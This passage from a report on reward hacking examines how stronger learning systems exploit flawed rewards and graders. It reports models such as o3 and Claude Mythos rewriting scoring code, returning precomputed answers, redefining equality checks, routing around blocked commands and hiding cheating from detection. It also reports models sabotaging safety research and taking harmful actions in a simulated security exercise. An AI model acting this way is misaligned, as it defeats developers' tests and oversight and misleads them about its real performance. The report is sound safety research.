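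| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

The χ² limit prevented the collapse in every task. It also gained about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose, but only 11% in the pandemic task. A limit that keeps a strong learner close to existing behaviour can also keep it from much better behaviour. These results use the penalty strength that scored best on the objective, and a designer who can't measure the objective would have to choose the strength some other way.

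### Revising the reward as the policy improves

Developers can also keep training and repair the reward whenever the model finds a flaw, instead of holding the policy back. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, under their theorem's assumptions, the optimal policy for a reward repaired by their method scores no worse on the objective than a reference policy. This guarantee applies to a learner strong enough to find the optimal policy, but the score can still fall during further training, as it did in their glucose task.

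If a monitor catches a model exploiting a grader, the developer can fix the grader or penalise the model. METR recommends fixing the grader. A penalty discourages the exploits the monitor catches but leaves full reward for those it misses, so the model may learn to cheat less visibly. METR cites experiments in which heavy optimisation led models to evade the monitor.

Fixing one flaw may also lead the model to exploit another. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that after the Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions, its coding agents tried other commands to get around the block. In another case, OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system for over two months. OpenAI withdrew their access and patched the vulnerabilities, but within days the models found a new way to use the same system to communicate.

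Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that when an evaluator and a model keep adapting to each other, they may come to share blind spots instead of removing them. Each repaired reward therefore needs a new test, preferably with an evaluator that was not used in the repair.

### Graders that newer models exploited

METR's tasks are close to a direct test of whether a good result carries over from one learner to a stronger one. METR had designed the tasks to resist cheating and tried them on people and AI agents, but newer models still cheated. When asked to write a fast program, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated and returned it. In another run, it redefined "equal" so that every comparison with the right answer succeeded. People had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one similar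 case among them.

These scores were not training rewards for o3. METR infers that the model learned to cheat during training on similar tasks.

The coding company Cursor tested models on fixed benchmarks with and without ways to look up the answers. On SWE-bench Pro, removing that access lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than 1 point, but lowered the newer Opus 4.8 Max's by 14.1 points and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 by 20.7. Anyone who had checked the benchmark with Opus 4.6 might have thought the leaked answers didn't matter. The drop did not grow in the same way across GPT models.

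Opus 4.6 was not honest on every task either. Rogero cites a METR report in which it attempted exploits in about 80% of runs on an early version of another coding benchmark. Rogero's survey finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often, though their methods of cheating have become more sophisticated.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview also describes cheating on graders, according to the online summary *Reward Hacking*. In two cases, the model changed a scoring system so that it always returned perfect marks. In another, it submitted a less suspicious answer instead of a nearly perfect one that was obviously the result of cheating, and it mentioned avoiding detection in its reasoning. These cases don't show how often the model cheats, but the last one suggests that checking for implausibly high scores will miss some exploits.

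The effects of a flawed reward can also spread beyond the task. Rogero describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which a model that learned to exploit its training tasks became more deceptive and sabotaged safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

A small flaw can pass from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins and similar creatures increasingly often. Rogero explains that a reward model for a "nerdy" personality had favoured answers that mentioned them, and OpenAI then used some of the resulting text to train later models. The later models therefore started out with the habit, whatever their capability.

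Newer models can behave better than older ones. Anthropic simulated a security exercise based on incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems. Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic thinks changes to its training environments probably reduced the biased reasoning behind such actions. It also says reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

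### Less need for guidance, less room for error

Stronger learners need less help from the reward, which is one reason for optimism. The foraging bird no longer needed the variety bonus once it could plan eight steps ahead, and a far-sighted agent in the maze doesn't need the progress bonus that it might exploit. As learners improve, designers may therefore be able to replace helpful but unfaithful rewards with faithful ones, at least until they move on to harder tasks.

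A reason for pessimism is that stronger learners can exploit smaller errors. In the corridor, work gives a reward of 1 per step, and the faulty sensor is five unrewarded moves away. A planner that looks d steps ahead, with d greater than 5, leaves its work if the sensor gives a reward of more than d/(d − 5) per step, and this threshold falls as d grows.

| Steps the planner looks ahead | Sensor reward above which it stops working |
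|---|---|
| 8 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 1.05 |

A planner that looks eight steps ahead goes to the sensor only if it gives more than two and a half times as much reward as work. For a planner that looks 100 steps ahead, 6% more reward than work is enough. In both cases, going to the sensor lowers the designer's score from 1 per step to 0.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different kinds of flaw. A progress bonus guides the learner, and the designer can remove it once the learner no longer needs it. A faulty sensor or an incomplete test suite measures success imperfectly, but removing it may leave the designer with no way to score the task. METR's graders scored results without rewarding particular steps, and o3 still exploited them.

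A learner that better understands what the designer wants may still cheat. After o3 produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original instructions and in 95% when told to use only methods the designer had probably intended. With 20 runs for each version, the difference could be chance, but the added instruction clearly didn't stop o3 from planning to cheat.
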